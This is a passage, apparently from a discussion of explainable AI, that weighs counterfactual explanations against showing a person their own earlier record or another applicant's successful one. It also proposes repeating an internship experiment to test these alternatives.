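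The results for counterfactuals don't show how well these other comparisons would work. Upadhyay and colleagues' participants tended to copy the target they saw. If Jane copied her own past record or the typical approved applicant's, she would aim for far more points than she needs. But a real record might make her ask which differences mattered, as the ranked list did for some of the career counsellors. Researchers could test this by repeating the internship experiment with the student's own earlier application, or another student's successful one, in place of the counterfactual.
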